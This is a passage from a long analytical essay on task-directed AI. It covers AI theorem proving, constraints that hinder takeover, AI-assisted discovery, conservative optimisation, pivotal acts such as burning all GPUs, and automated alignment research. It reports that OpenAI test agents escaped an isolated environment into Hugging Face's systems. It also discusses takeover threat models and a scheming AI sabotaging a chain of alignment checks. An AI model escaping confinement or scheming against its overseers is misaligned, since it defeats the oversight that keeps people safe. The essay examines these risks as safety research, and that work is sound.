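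About 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The other 58% depend on human reviewers. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

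In a report on earlier OpenAI results, SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that even with a Lean proof, a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. The Lean proof can also differ from the one in the paper. OpenAI claims to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

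Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has run a test more relevant to Arbital's oracle. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 difficult open problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how each AI worked on a computer without network access but with an offline library of 476,000 papers. A separate program compared the AI's proof with a trusted statement of the problem. People had to trust that program, its isolated environment and the core of Lean, but not the AI. The main difference from the oracle is that Epoch kept the proofs.

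Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first results on a set of 68 problems. Each AI had one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved two, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra reached five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch concluded in September 2026 that mathematical breakthroughs by AI were "real but still fairly uncommon". By 29 October, the number of problems solved by anyone had risen to 17, many of them through OpenAI's release.

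The gap between two and 17 doesn't measure how much the confinement reduced performance, since the models, budgets and rules all differed. But Epoch's requirement that proofs pass an automatic checker clearly adds a lot of work. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean, mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. An AI that must satisfy an automatic checker may therefore fail to report a theorem it has already proved.

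### Useful, transformative or pivotal?

An AI that can settle an open Erdős problem for a few hundred dollars is useful by any ordinary standard. Arbital's objection holds only because its standard for usefulness is saving the world, so "not pivotal" would be more accurate than "useless".

The results may be transformative for mathematics. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, said that the October release began a new era for the subject. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a profile of the mathematician Terence Tao that describes Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up complex problems. But a transformative task has to change the wider world, and the evidence for that is mostly prediction. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that the new ability could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. OpenAI says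 in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that discoveries may have a wide range of applications.

A famous theorem may have no practical effect. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it. Even if the proof is correct, many physicists will hardly notice, because the theory's predictions already match their data and they assumed it was sound.

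In a potentially more important claim from the same day, OpenAI says that its model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. According to Inc. Russia, the model did this by finding a faster algorithm, and three specialists are checking the work. Arbital's oracle would have reported only that the hypothesis was false and discarded the algorithm. Letting people see the proof makes the AI more useful, but it also gives an untrusted AI a much wider channel for influencing them. The algorithm might still have little practical value, since a method that is faster in theory can be slower on every problem of realistic size.

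None of these results seems pivotal. No one has explained how any of them would prevent a dangerous AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares's challenge to name the theorem remains unanswered.

Theorem proving also shows why the objections to capability limits and goal limits need separate answers. A conservative goal concept would barely interfere with proving theorems. If the approved examples are proofs that passed the checker, even a proof of an open problem is another example of the same kind. The AI could accept the goal and still be confined too tightly to help much, which is the reverse of the strawberry case.

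### Constraints that mostly hinder takeover

A forum essay argues that constraints can make it much harder for an AI to take over the world without making most jobs harder. An AI that needs capability X to take over without constraints would need a higher capability Y to do so with them. With enough constraints, Y might be far above what the first advanced AIs can do. In terms of the argument about weakness, the constraints raise D a lot and U only slightly, which could leave room for an AI that is both useful and safe.

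The essay's example is an order to build at most a million paperclips in the next year for under $10,000, without causing anyone's death or greatly shortening anyone's life. A paperclip factory can easily meet these conditions. An AI that wanted to take over would have to disable armies, which is hard without killing anyone, and it couldn't spend 20 years secretly preparing. The constraints hinder takeover because takeover involves many steps that making paperclips doesn't.

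A critic replied that safeguards tend to fail together. If ten safeguards each had a 50% chance of failing independently, the chance that all ten failed would be about 0.1%. If one trick could defeat them all, the chance would be 50%. The same people usually think of all the safeguards, so an AI that finds a method they never imagined may get past several at once. The essay's author answered that some limits are hard to get around by any method, such as having only one second to conquer medieval France. Another critic objected that severe limits would also stop an AI from doing useful work that needs long-term planning.

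The reply works well for paperclips, but it has two weaknesses. First, most of its constraints are part of the AI's goal, so they work only if training actually gives the AI that goal, a problem the essay doesn't solve. Second, the constraints barely limit the AI's usefulness only when the job and a takeover require different steps. For example, Epoch could cut its AIs off from the network because they didn't need network access to prove theorems.

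Other jobs overlap much more with what people want to prevent. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of the technology company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that this happened during a cybersecurity test, so the agents needed much the same skills for the test as for the escape. OpenAI began training its mathematical model after the escape, on 28 August.

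The strawberry task is closer to the cybersecurity test than to the paperclip order. An AI inventing the biotechnology would need laboratories, DNA and perhaps years to plan, and it could use all of these to do serious harm. Constraints that kept it from misusing them would probably also make the strawberries harder to build.

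## Have large benefits come from familiar kinds of outcome?

Some of the largest benefits in history came from familiar results that people reached by new methods or on a new scale. A conservative goal concept would have allowed much of this, but strict conservative planning would have blocked most of it. AI-assisted discovery has a more mixed record, because some of its results are valuable only if they differ from what people already have.

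Almost any result looks familiar if someone describes it vaguely enough. Penicillin was an unprecedented drug, but its effect was familiar if described only as "a sick person gets better." A fair test is whether people at the time already had accepted examples of the result, described as precisely as they would have described it when requesting it.

### An old product by a new method

Ammonia passes that test easily. Chemists had known the gas since the 18th century, and by 1900 farmers could buy fertilizer made from the ammonia that coke ovens gave off, but there was far too little of it. The air contains a practically unlimited supply of nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs that plants can't use.

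Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that he could combine nitrogen with hydrogen directly:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction is very slow at low temperatures, but heating it favours the reverse reaction, which breaks the ammonia up. Haber used high pressure, which favours ammonia because four molecules become two, and a catalyst to speed up the reaction. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF then had to make this work in a factory. Hot hydrogen under pressure made steel brittle, so early reactors burst. The team also needed a cheaper catalyst than Haber's osmium, and by 1912 it had tried about 2,500 substances in some 6,500 tests.

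BASF's first ammonia plant opened at Oppau, Germany, in 1913 and was making about 20 tonnes a day in 1914. The world now makes roughly 180 million tonnes a year, about 25,000 times that rate. Erisman, Sutton and colleagues estimated in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008) that fertilizer from this process fed 48% of the world's population.

An AI with a conservative concept of ammonia would have accepted everything the plant made, because its molecules were identical to those of existing ammonia. But a strict conservative planner would never have built the plant, because nobody had run a factory at such pressures before.

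But the amount was also new, and so were its effects. People now add roughly as much usable nitrogen to the land each year as natural processes do, and some of it pollutes rivers and coastal waters. Germany used the same ammonia to make explosives in the First World War, and in 1921 a store of fertilizer at Oppau exploded and killed more than 500 people. An AI that checked only the molecule would have missed all of this, just as an AI that checks burritos one at a time can miss what is wrong with a large set of them.

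### An old result everywhere at once

Smallpox eradication depended much less on a new method. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and North America and Europe were free of the disease by the early 1950s. But when the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967, smallpox still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about two million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The intensified campaign cost about $300 million.

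The improvements in method were modest. Freeze-dried vaccine survived in hot countries, and a needle with a forked tip used about a quarter as much vaccine. Health workers also learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, which worked even where they couldn't vaccinate everyone.

Whether the goal state was familiar depends on whether we consider individual countries or the whole world. Dozens of countries were already free of the disease, and the campaign only had to add more, but people had never deliberately eradicated a human disease worldwide. The matching strawberries are similarly hard to classify, because they are an unusual pair of ordinary objects.

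Part of the benefit of eradicating smallpox came from an unprecedented outcome, the absence of the disease from every country. A country that had eliminated smallpox still had to guard against travellers bringing it back. Once it was gone everywhere, every country could stop vaccinating. An AI that accepted "no smallpox in this country" as a goal, and achieved it in one country after another, would have reached the unprecedented outcome without ever accepting it as a goal. A conservative goal concept is therefore less restrictive than it looks, but also less protective, because a series of familiar results can add up to something nobody approved.

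### Crystals close to known ones

Google DeepMind's work on crystals shows that a familiar kind of result can be produced in enormous numbers without much benefit. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, describes the project, called GNoME. The system made many of its candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network predicted each candidate's energy, and the researchers checked promising ones with a standard physics calculation. A crystal counted as stable if separating into other known substances wouldn't lower its energy.

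The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier lists, and about 381,000 of them remained stable when the researchers also compared the new structures with one another. Scientists had previously known of about 48,000 stable structures. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that the method finds real substances, but it covers only about 0.2% of the 381,000.

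The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in a 2024 commentary in *Chemistry of Materials*. They found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. Many entries were simple variations on known substances, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling the entries "materials" before anyone had shown a use for them.

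Finding a stable crystal is a well-defined goal with thousands of examples, so a conservative AI could pursue it without difficulty. However, stability is only one of the properties people want in a material. A list of stable crystals this large may still contain something valuable, but finding it requires knowing which property to look for and then making the crystal.

### Antibiotics that had to be unfamiliar

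Antibiotics are different because a new one sometimes has to be unlike earlier ones to be useful. Bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs they meet, and a close relative of an old drug may fail against the same strains. In an MIT project described in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) therefore rejected candidates that too closely resembled any of 559 known antibacterial compounds.

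They measured resemblance with the Tanimoto similarity, which divides the number of chemical features two molecules share by the number that appear in either:

T(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The upper limit on the similarity T was 0.5. If two molecules have 40 features each and share 26, they have 54 distinct features in total, so T is 26/54, or about 0.48, and the candidate just passes. A conservative goal concept would have done almost the reverse and set a minimum similarity.

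The team first trained neural networks to predict whether a molecule would stop a bacterium's growth, using laboratory results for about 39,000 compounds per bacterium. The team then used two kinds of program to generate new molecules. One repeatedly altered a molecule and kept the versions predicted to work best, while the other had learned how molecules fit together from about 1.7 million known compounds. Some searches started from a promising chemical fragment and others from practically nothing.

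| Search | Molecules generated | Made and tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a fragment, against gonorrhoea | 7.5 million | 2 | 1 |
| From a shortened fragment, against *Staphylococcus aureus* | 18.3 million | 16 | 1, weakly |
| Without a fragment, against *S. aureus* | 29.0 million | 22 | 6 |

Krishnan and colleagues' headline result is seven active compounds out of 24, which apparently leaves out the middle row. Including that row gives eight out of 40, or 20%. Chemistry limited the gonorrhoea search more than biology did. The team shortlisted 80 molecules and tried to make 27, but made only two.

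Six successes out of 22 is a high rate for molecules that nobody had made before. When the team tested existing compounds its networks had selected, 7 of 66 worked against gonorrhoea and 19 of 130 against *S. aureus*. The comparison is rough because the tests used different concentrations and people had also screened the new designs by hand. With only 22 compounds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 48%. Still, these results don't suggest that unfamiliar molecules did worse.

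The best gonorrhoea compound, NG1, reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice about a thousandfold. It seems to attack a protein called LptA, which no existing antibiotic targets. DN1, the best compound from the search without a fragment, reduced drug-resistant *S. aureus* in mouse skin wounds about tenfold, roughly as much as an existing antibiotic did. Only nine mice received NG1 and six received DN1, and neither compound is a medicine yet.

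Variants of a successful compound didn't always work. The team made 74 variants of NG1, and only eight worked against the bacterium. Those eight needed concentrations of 16 to 32 micrograms per millilitre to stop its growth, compared with 0.5 for NG1. A rule that allowed only close variants of a working drug would therefore have allowed many ineffective ones.

Whether the outcome was familiar depends on what the AI is ordered to do. If the order is to cure the infection, the molecule is just the means, and the result is an ordinary healthy animal. If the order is to make an antibiotic, the molecule is the result, and the project deliberately looked for one without close precedents. A conservative AI could follow the first order but might refuse the second. However, the order to cure is harder to check in advance, because an AI judging only the cure might accept a drug that does harm years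 later. Krishnan and colleagues addressed part of this risk by screening for toxicity on human cells, but nobody has tested either compound in people.

Other AI-designed molecules don't need to be so different. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude models to design proteins that stick to a chosen target, a kind of product already common in medicine. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked, although the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that at least one design worked for 14 of the targets. It also notes that two outside laboratories did the tests, but Anthropic reported the results itself. Most of the targets are common benchmarks in protein design, so designing proteins for a new disease might be harder.

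### A search for something odd

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the result of asking its AI to find something unfamiliar. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes a search for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in data covering 1.9 billion protein clusters. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each.

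One of the agents noticed a long row of repeated DNA beside an enzyme gene in a virus that infects bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Yoon and colleagues named the new system ART and showed in laboratory tests that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs.

The finding was fairly close to known examples. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that in 2021 researchers had described such an enzyme, and a non-coding stretch of DNA beside it, in a virus called MarsHill. The new part was recognising the repeats and connecting them with the enzyme and a neighbouring gene. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a Stanford team had independently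 described a comparable but distinct system.

A group at the University of Copenhagen then disputed the claim that the AI had made the discovery independently. One of its researchers said the group had been sharing its work with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). A match wouldn't prove that the agents used the group's work. Yoon and colleagues say the transcripts show Claude spotting the repeats directly in the DNA. But the transcripts can't show everything that influenced the model during training, so they don't settle the dispute.

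If the Copenhagen group is right about the match, the system was already familiar to at least a few people. To measure how far an AI went beyond its examples, someone would need to know all of them, which is very hard when a model was trained on vast amounts of text.

It is also too early to count ART as a benefit because its practical value, like that of most theorems AI has proved, is still a prediction. Amodei called the finding preliminary and said it might lead to a new way of editing genes. As of late October 2026, Anthropic still described the system's function as unknown, so there is no success rate to report.

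An AI with a conservative goal concept could have done this search. The task was to produce reports on unusual genes, and a report is a familiar kind of result even if its subject is strange. Feng Zhang, one of the scientists who developed CRISPR, has led searches that stayed closer to known systems. The McGovern Institute describes one in which his team started from the part of a CRISPR protein that binds its RNA guide and looked for similar structures. This is a good way to find relatives of a useful system, but it can't find one that lacks the starting feature.

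### Penalizing unfamiliar designs

These cases don't show the effect of conservatism itself, because nobody ran the same search with and without it. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison. A program received a fixed set of designs with their scores, such as robot bodies and how well they walked, and had to propose better designs without testing any along the way.

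The obvious method, which tends to fail, is to train a neural network to predict the scores and then keep adjusting a design to raise the prediction. It fails because the network's predictions are unreliable for designs unlike its examples. Some of these predictions are much too high, and a search for the highest prediction leads to those designs.

Trabucco and colleagues trained the network to be more pessimistic about such designs. In slightly simplified form, training minimizes

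½ · E_D[(f(x) − y)²] + α · (E_S[f(x)] − E_D[f(x)])

Here f(x) is the predicted score of design x and y is its real score. E_D is an average over the known designs, and E_S is an average over the designs that the search reaches when it starts from known ones and moves towards higher predictions. The first term rewards accuracy on the known designs. The second lowers predictions for designs the search reaches and raises them for known ones, and α sets how strongly. The penalty therefore targets the unfamiliar designs that the search would reach, and a new design can still be chosen if the evidence for it is good enough.

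The same group later published a collection of test problems, *Design-Bench* (2022), with results for both methods. The table gives the approximate score of the best of 128 proposed designs. A score of 1 matches the best design in a larger set, part of which the researchers had hidden from the programs.

| Problem | Best known design | Plain search | Search with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-shaped robot | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
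| D'Kitty, a four-legged robot | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The penalty on unfamiliar designs helped enormously with the ant. The program found a robot far better than any of its examples when it used the penalty, but without it even the best of 128 proposals was worse than a design the program already had. Caution about the unfamiliar therefore didn't prevent improvement. With the superconductors, the penalty reduced the gain. Both methods improved on the best known design, but the cautious one gained only about a third as much. However, the superconductor scores came from a learned model, so the bolder designs may only have looked better.

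Later researchers have mostly found other ways to deal with untrustworthy predictions. Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, trained a model to generate designs directly from a desired score, and reported a better average rank than the conservative method across several Design-Bench problems. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) treats the problem as one of ranking designs, so the model doesn't have to predict their exact scores. A simple penalty on unfamiliar designs is therefore not the best known method. But familiarity still matters in the newer methods, because a generator trained on known designs has to learn from them what a sensible design looks like.

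This experiment supports Christiano's view more than conservative goal concepts. The goal was always a robot that walked well. The program avoided strange designs only because it had poor grounds for expecting them to succeed, much as Christiano expected of an AI making burritos. An AI with a conservative goal concept would reject a sufficiently strange robot even if it were certain that the robot walked perfectly. The experiment also gave each design a single score and ignored side effects, so it provides little evidence about safety.

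### Successes, failures and people

Pursuing a familiar kind of outcome by familiar means isn't enough to ensure success. Ammonia synthesis and smallpox eradication are famous because they succeeded. In 1955, WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria that was much like the one against smallpox. Several countries had already eliminated malaria, and the campaign relied on known insecticides and drugs. WHO gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969, partly because mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticides and the parasites to the drugs.

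Someone could also pick examples that point the other way, such as the first nuclear reactor and the first computer network. Each produced something without close precedents, and people have benefited a great deal from both kinds of technology. A better test would take a list of major benefits compiled for another purpose and have several people independently judge what was new about each. Without such a test, the cases can show that familiar outcomes are sometimes enough for a very large benefit, but not how often.

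People also did much of the selection in the AI cases. In the largest antibiotic search, they cut 4,831 candidates to 90 by hand. They obtained 22 of those, and laboratory tests eliminated 16. Human scientists carried out all of Anthropic's experiments on ART. It was acceptable for the AI to be wrong most of the time because a bad candidate led only to a failed test. An AI that acted on its own proposals would need a far lower error rate, or an evaluator as reliable as these people and laboratories.

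All of these jobs are much easier than the strawberry task. A candidate antibiotic has a few dozen atoms, and a laboratory can find out within days whether it stops bacteria from growing, whereas a strawberry has millions of cells to match and check. The AI systems that designed the antibiotics were also passively safe, because they had no way to seize a laboratory or build another AI. They are evidence that a search can find useful things when people check it, but they didn't test whether a goal limit would hold in a system that isn't passively safe.

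## Does a task that averts an AI catastrophe need an unprecedented outcome?

Averting an AI catastrophe probably takes a very large change in the world, but the result doesn't have to be a new kind of outcome. Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act, if it works, shows that averting a catastrophe needs a powerful AI, but not that the goal state must be unlike anything people have accepted before. Only one of the four candidates discussed here clearly requires such a goal state, and the candidate that Yudkowsky and Soares now favour might not need an AI at all.

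### Why a cure for cancer doesn't count

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, whereas an existential catastrophe makes a large negative difference.

A cure for cancer would save millions of people every year, but it wouldn't be pivotal, because companies would go on building more powerful AIs and nobody would know any better how to make them safe. Arbital also describes proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars in the stock market as non-pivotal.

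A pivotal act has to make the difference more or less by itself. The definition is deliberately narrow because people whose projects matter less than they hoped can nearly always find a chain of reasons why their work is relevant. For example, if robotic cars put truckers out of work, the economy might grow more slowly, countries might become more hostile to one another, and an AI arms race might be harder to prevent, so someone could argue that a paper on trucking jobs helps to save the world. According to Arbital, such a paper would be only one small input among a great many.

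Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Most cards are ordinary AIs, and the aces are superintelligences, red if good and black if fatal. Dealing stops at the first ace. A card that changed the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. One that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slowed the dealing by 1% wouldn't be pivotal either.

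Some critics think this definition draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions, and they are partly right. If eight billion lives are at stake, raising the chance of averting catastrophe by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, and eighty such improvements would raise the chance from 10% to 90%. The definition is a poor guide to what is worth doing in general, but it is more useful to the builders of a task-directed AI, who need to know what a single task would have to achieve to justify the risk of building the AI.

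### Why the act would have to be large

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues roughly as follows:

1. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so other groups will catch up with the first one able to destroy the world with an AI. He puts the number at five more groups within two years.
2. Building a weak, safe AI doesn't stop those other groups.
3. So while few groups have a powerful AI, one of them has to use it for something that prevents everybody else from building a dangerous one.
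4. That takes a great deal of power, and no AI with so much power is safe merely because it is weak.

Yudkowsky's last step is to claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. Such an act would have to be something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do, that would stop every other group, and that people couldn't do today without the AI. As evidence, he says that people have looked for one and nobody has been able to name one. He adds that there was never any reason to expect one to exist.

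A failed search is only weak evidence for a claim about every possible act. The third condition deserves more attention. Yudkowsky says people can't solve the problem today partly because they don't know how, and partly because opponents of about equal strength don't want it solved. An act that takes enormous power against determined opponents may take very little if they agree to it. The size of the act needed therefore depends on politics as well as technology.

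### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on which companies train most AI systems). An AI would have to design nanomachines that find and destroy the chips. The wiki page *Pivotal act* quotes a version from a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." The word "only" limits the AI in the same way as "do nothing else" in the strawberry task, although this comparison is an inference.

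Yudkowsky isn't proposing to carry out the pivotal act he uses as an example. The nanomachines would have to hunt through an extremely complicated open environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He thinks people consider every pivotal act he knows of politically unacceptable, so he picked one he can honestly say he doesn't advocate.

He calls burning all the GPUs a "mild overestimate" of the power that a pivotal act requires. If no easier act would do, burning them would be the correct plan and he couldn't disown it. He uses the example to test alignment proposals by asking how each would help to align an AI that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He finds that many clever-sounding proposals fail, either because the AI in question couldn't do anything so powerful or because it could and the proposal wouldn't make it safe.

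Forum critics have suggested that melting the GPUs is too small an example. People would rebuild the chip factories, and governments would treat the group responsible as an enemy. The AI would also have to keep anyone from making new chips, perhaps for decades, and protect its operators from several armies. One defender of pivotal acts conceded that melting the GPUs once wouldn't be pivotal.

### From "very powerful" to "unprecedented"

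Yudkowsky also argues that a pivotal act is far from anything developers can train an AI to do. Training takes a huge number of attempts, and developers can't let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology. An AI wouldn't get a thousand tries at burning all the GPUs, because people would notice. It would have to apply what it learned on cheap, safe problems to an expensive and dangerous one, and its alignment would have to carry over along with its skill. People couldn't check the plan beforehand, because they want the AI for its ability to find plans that they can't.

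If he is right, conservative planning has a serious problem, because the AI would need methods that nobody has approved. But his argument gives much less reason to think that the goal state must be unprecedented. An AI could learn what a broken GPU is from thousands of examples, even if none involved nanomachines. As with ammonia and smallpox, a familiar kind of result may need a new method or a new scale. A matching pair of strawberries, by contrast, would be unprecedented but would change almost nothing in the world.

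There is an even more familiar goal state. Nobody has yet built an AI that wiped out humanity, so "no such AI exists" describes the world as it is. It would be a dreadful order to give, though. The job would never end, and an AI carrying it out would have a reason to control everyone who might build a computer. The description also leaves out everything that people would want to know about how the AI keeps the world that way. Anyone giving a real order would have to ask for something more specific, such as one of these:

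| Candidate | Goal state | Means | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy all GPUs | Familiar for a single chip, since chips break every day | New: self-replicating nanomachines | New: every GPU on Earth |
| Emulate human researchers | New: a human mind running on a computer | New: detailed brain scans and a way to run them | Familiar in number, new in speed |
| Automate alignment research | Mostly familiar: papers, code and test results | Partly new: AIs choose and run the experiments | New: more research than people could produce |
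| Verify an international halt | Familiar: idle or inspected data centres | Mostly familiar: treaties and inspections | New: every country, for many years |

The first row depends on whether the AI compares its examples with the result for each chip or with the whole world's supply of chips. The result for a single chip will resemble the examples, but an empty world supply will not, just as the matching strawberries would not if the AI judged them as a pair.

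Brain emulation is the clearest case of an unprecedented outcome. In Arbital's version, people tell a limited AI to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. They then run about fifty researchers 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives each one a century of thinking time in less than four days. Arbital counts this as pivotal, even though the researchers might still fail to solve alignment, because they could work without hurrying while little time passed for everyone else. Nobody has ever run a human mind on a computer, so people have no approved examples to show the AI. A slightly damaged mind might also be hard to tell from a healthy one.

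### Sharing the work among institutions

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no AI is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to avert an AI catastrophe alone. He takes this as a reason not to have anyone attempt it alone. He distinguishes a pivotal act from a pivotal outcome, which many institutions could bring about together.

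His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use a burst of electromagnetic energy to disable any computers that seem to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed this on the world, but a pivotal process could achieve the same result if some states and companies designed the devices and others installed them in their own territory.

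Critch thinks the shared route is safer and in some ways easier. A company that plans to burn everyone else's GPUs frightens its rivals, who then hurry to get a powerful AI first. It also has to hire people who are willing to destroy other people's property, and its managers may wonder whether those employees will one day turn on them. Instead, well before it has an AI that could overpower its rivals, a company could show neutral outsiders what its systems can do and win their support for regulation.

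Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked how anyone would monitor every computer in the world, what violence countries would face if they refused, and who would control the weapons. He wrote that he had chosen burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary". Another critic pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. People understand why a plague is frightening and have plenty of ideas for regulation, but the world hasn't banned the research.

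In the discussion under Critch's post, one participant explained that engineers can already make simple systems almost impossible to hack, by using code that nobody can change and several computers that check one another. Another answered that a system for detecting rogue AI couldn't be simple, because it would have to process complicated information from everywhere and receive regular updates, and both would give an attacker a way in.

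Yudkowsky seems right that Critch's example is too vague to assess. A worldwide network for disabling computers would also be unprecedented, whether one group built it or a hundred did. But Critch's main point still holds. If the owners of the computers agree to the change, no AI has to be powerful enough to defeat them, and most of the danger in Yudkowsky's example came from needing an AI that powerful.

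### Can AIs do the alignment research?

An AI that does alignment research wouldn't have to overpower anyone. It would produce papers, code and experiments, all of which people have produced before, and the hope is that enough of them would show how to make much stronger AIs safe. By Arbital's standard, a modest contribution to the field isn't pivotal, so the AI would have to go far beyond what people could do in the time available.

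Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to trick a model into harmful answers. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

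(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score √(0.5 × 0.2), or about 32%. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark would score zero, however well it did on the rest.

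For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was the best of about 150.

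The agents achieved most of this with familiar methods. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach from the existing literature. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI judged novel. These scored at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a broader test of the models' behaviour, the novel method did much better for power-seeking but worse for flattery.

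In a test closer to the real plan, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A weaker AI can therefore help train a stronger one, at least where people know what to measure.

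*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result when there was no score to improve. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

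The agents did all the engineering without help but failed at deciding what was worth doing. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credit unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended accepting a draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

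Two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who have spent months on a question may prefer their own way of answering it. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which might do better. Still, across the two experiments, the agents did well when someone had already defined a score for the problem and badly when they had to judge for themselves whether they had learned anything. Aligning a superintelligence looks more like the second kind of problem, because nobody can safely deploy one to see what it does.

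### Trusting the researcher

The obvious objection is that the plan needs a trustworthy AI to produce one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe the plan as a chain. People confirm that a first AI isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). That AI helps show that a slightly stronger one isn't scheming, the second does the same for a third, and so on. If the first AI is scheming, it can sabotage everything that follows.

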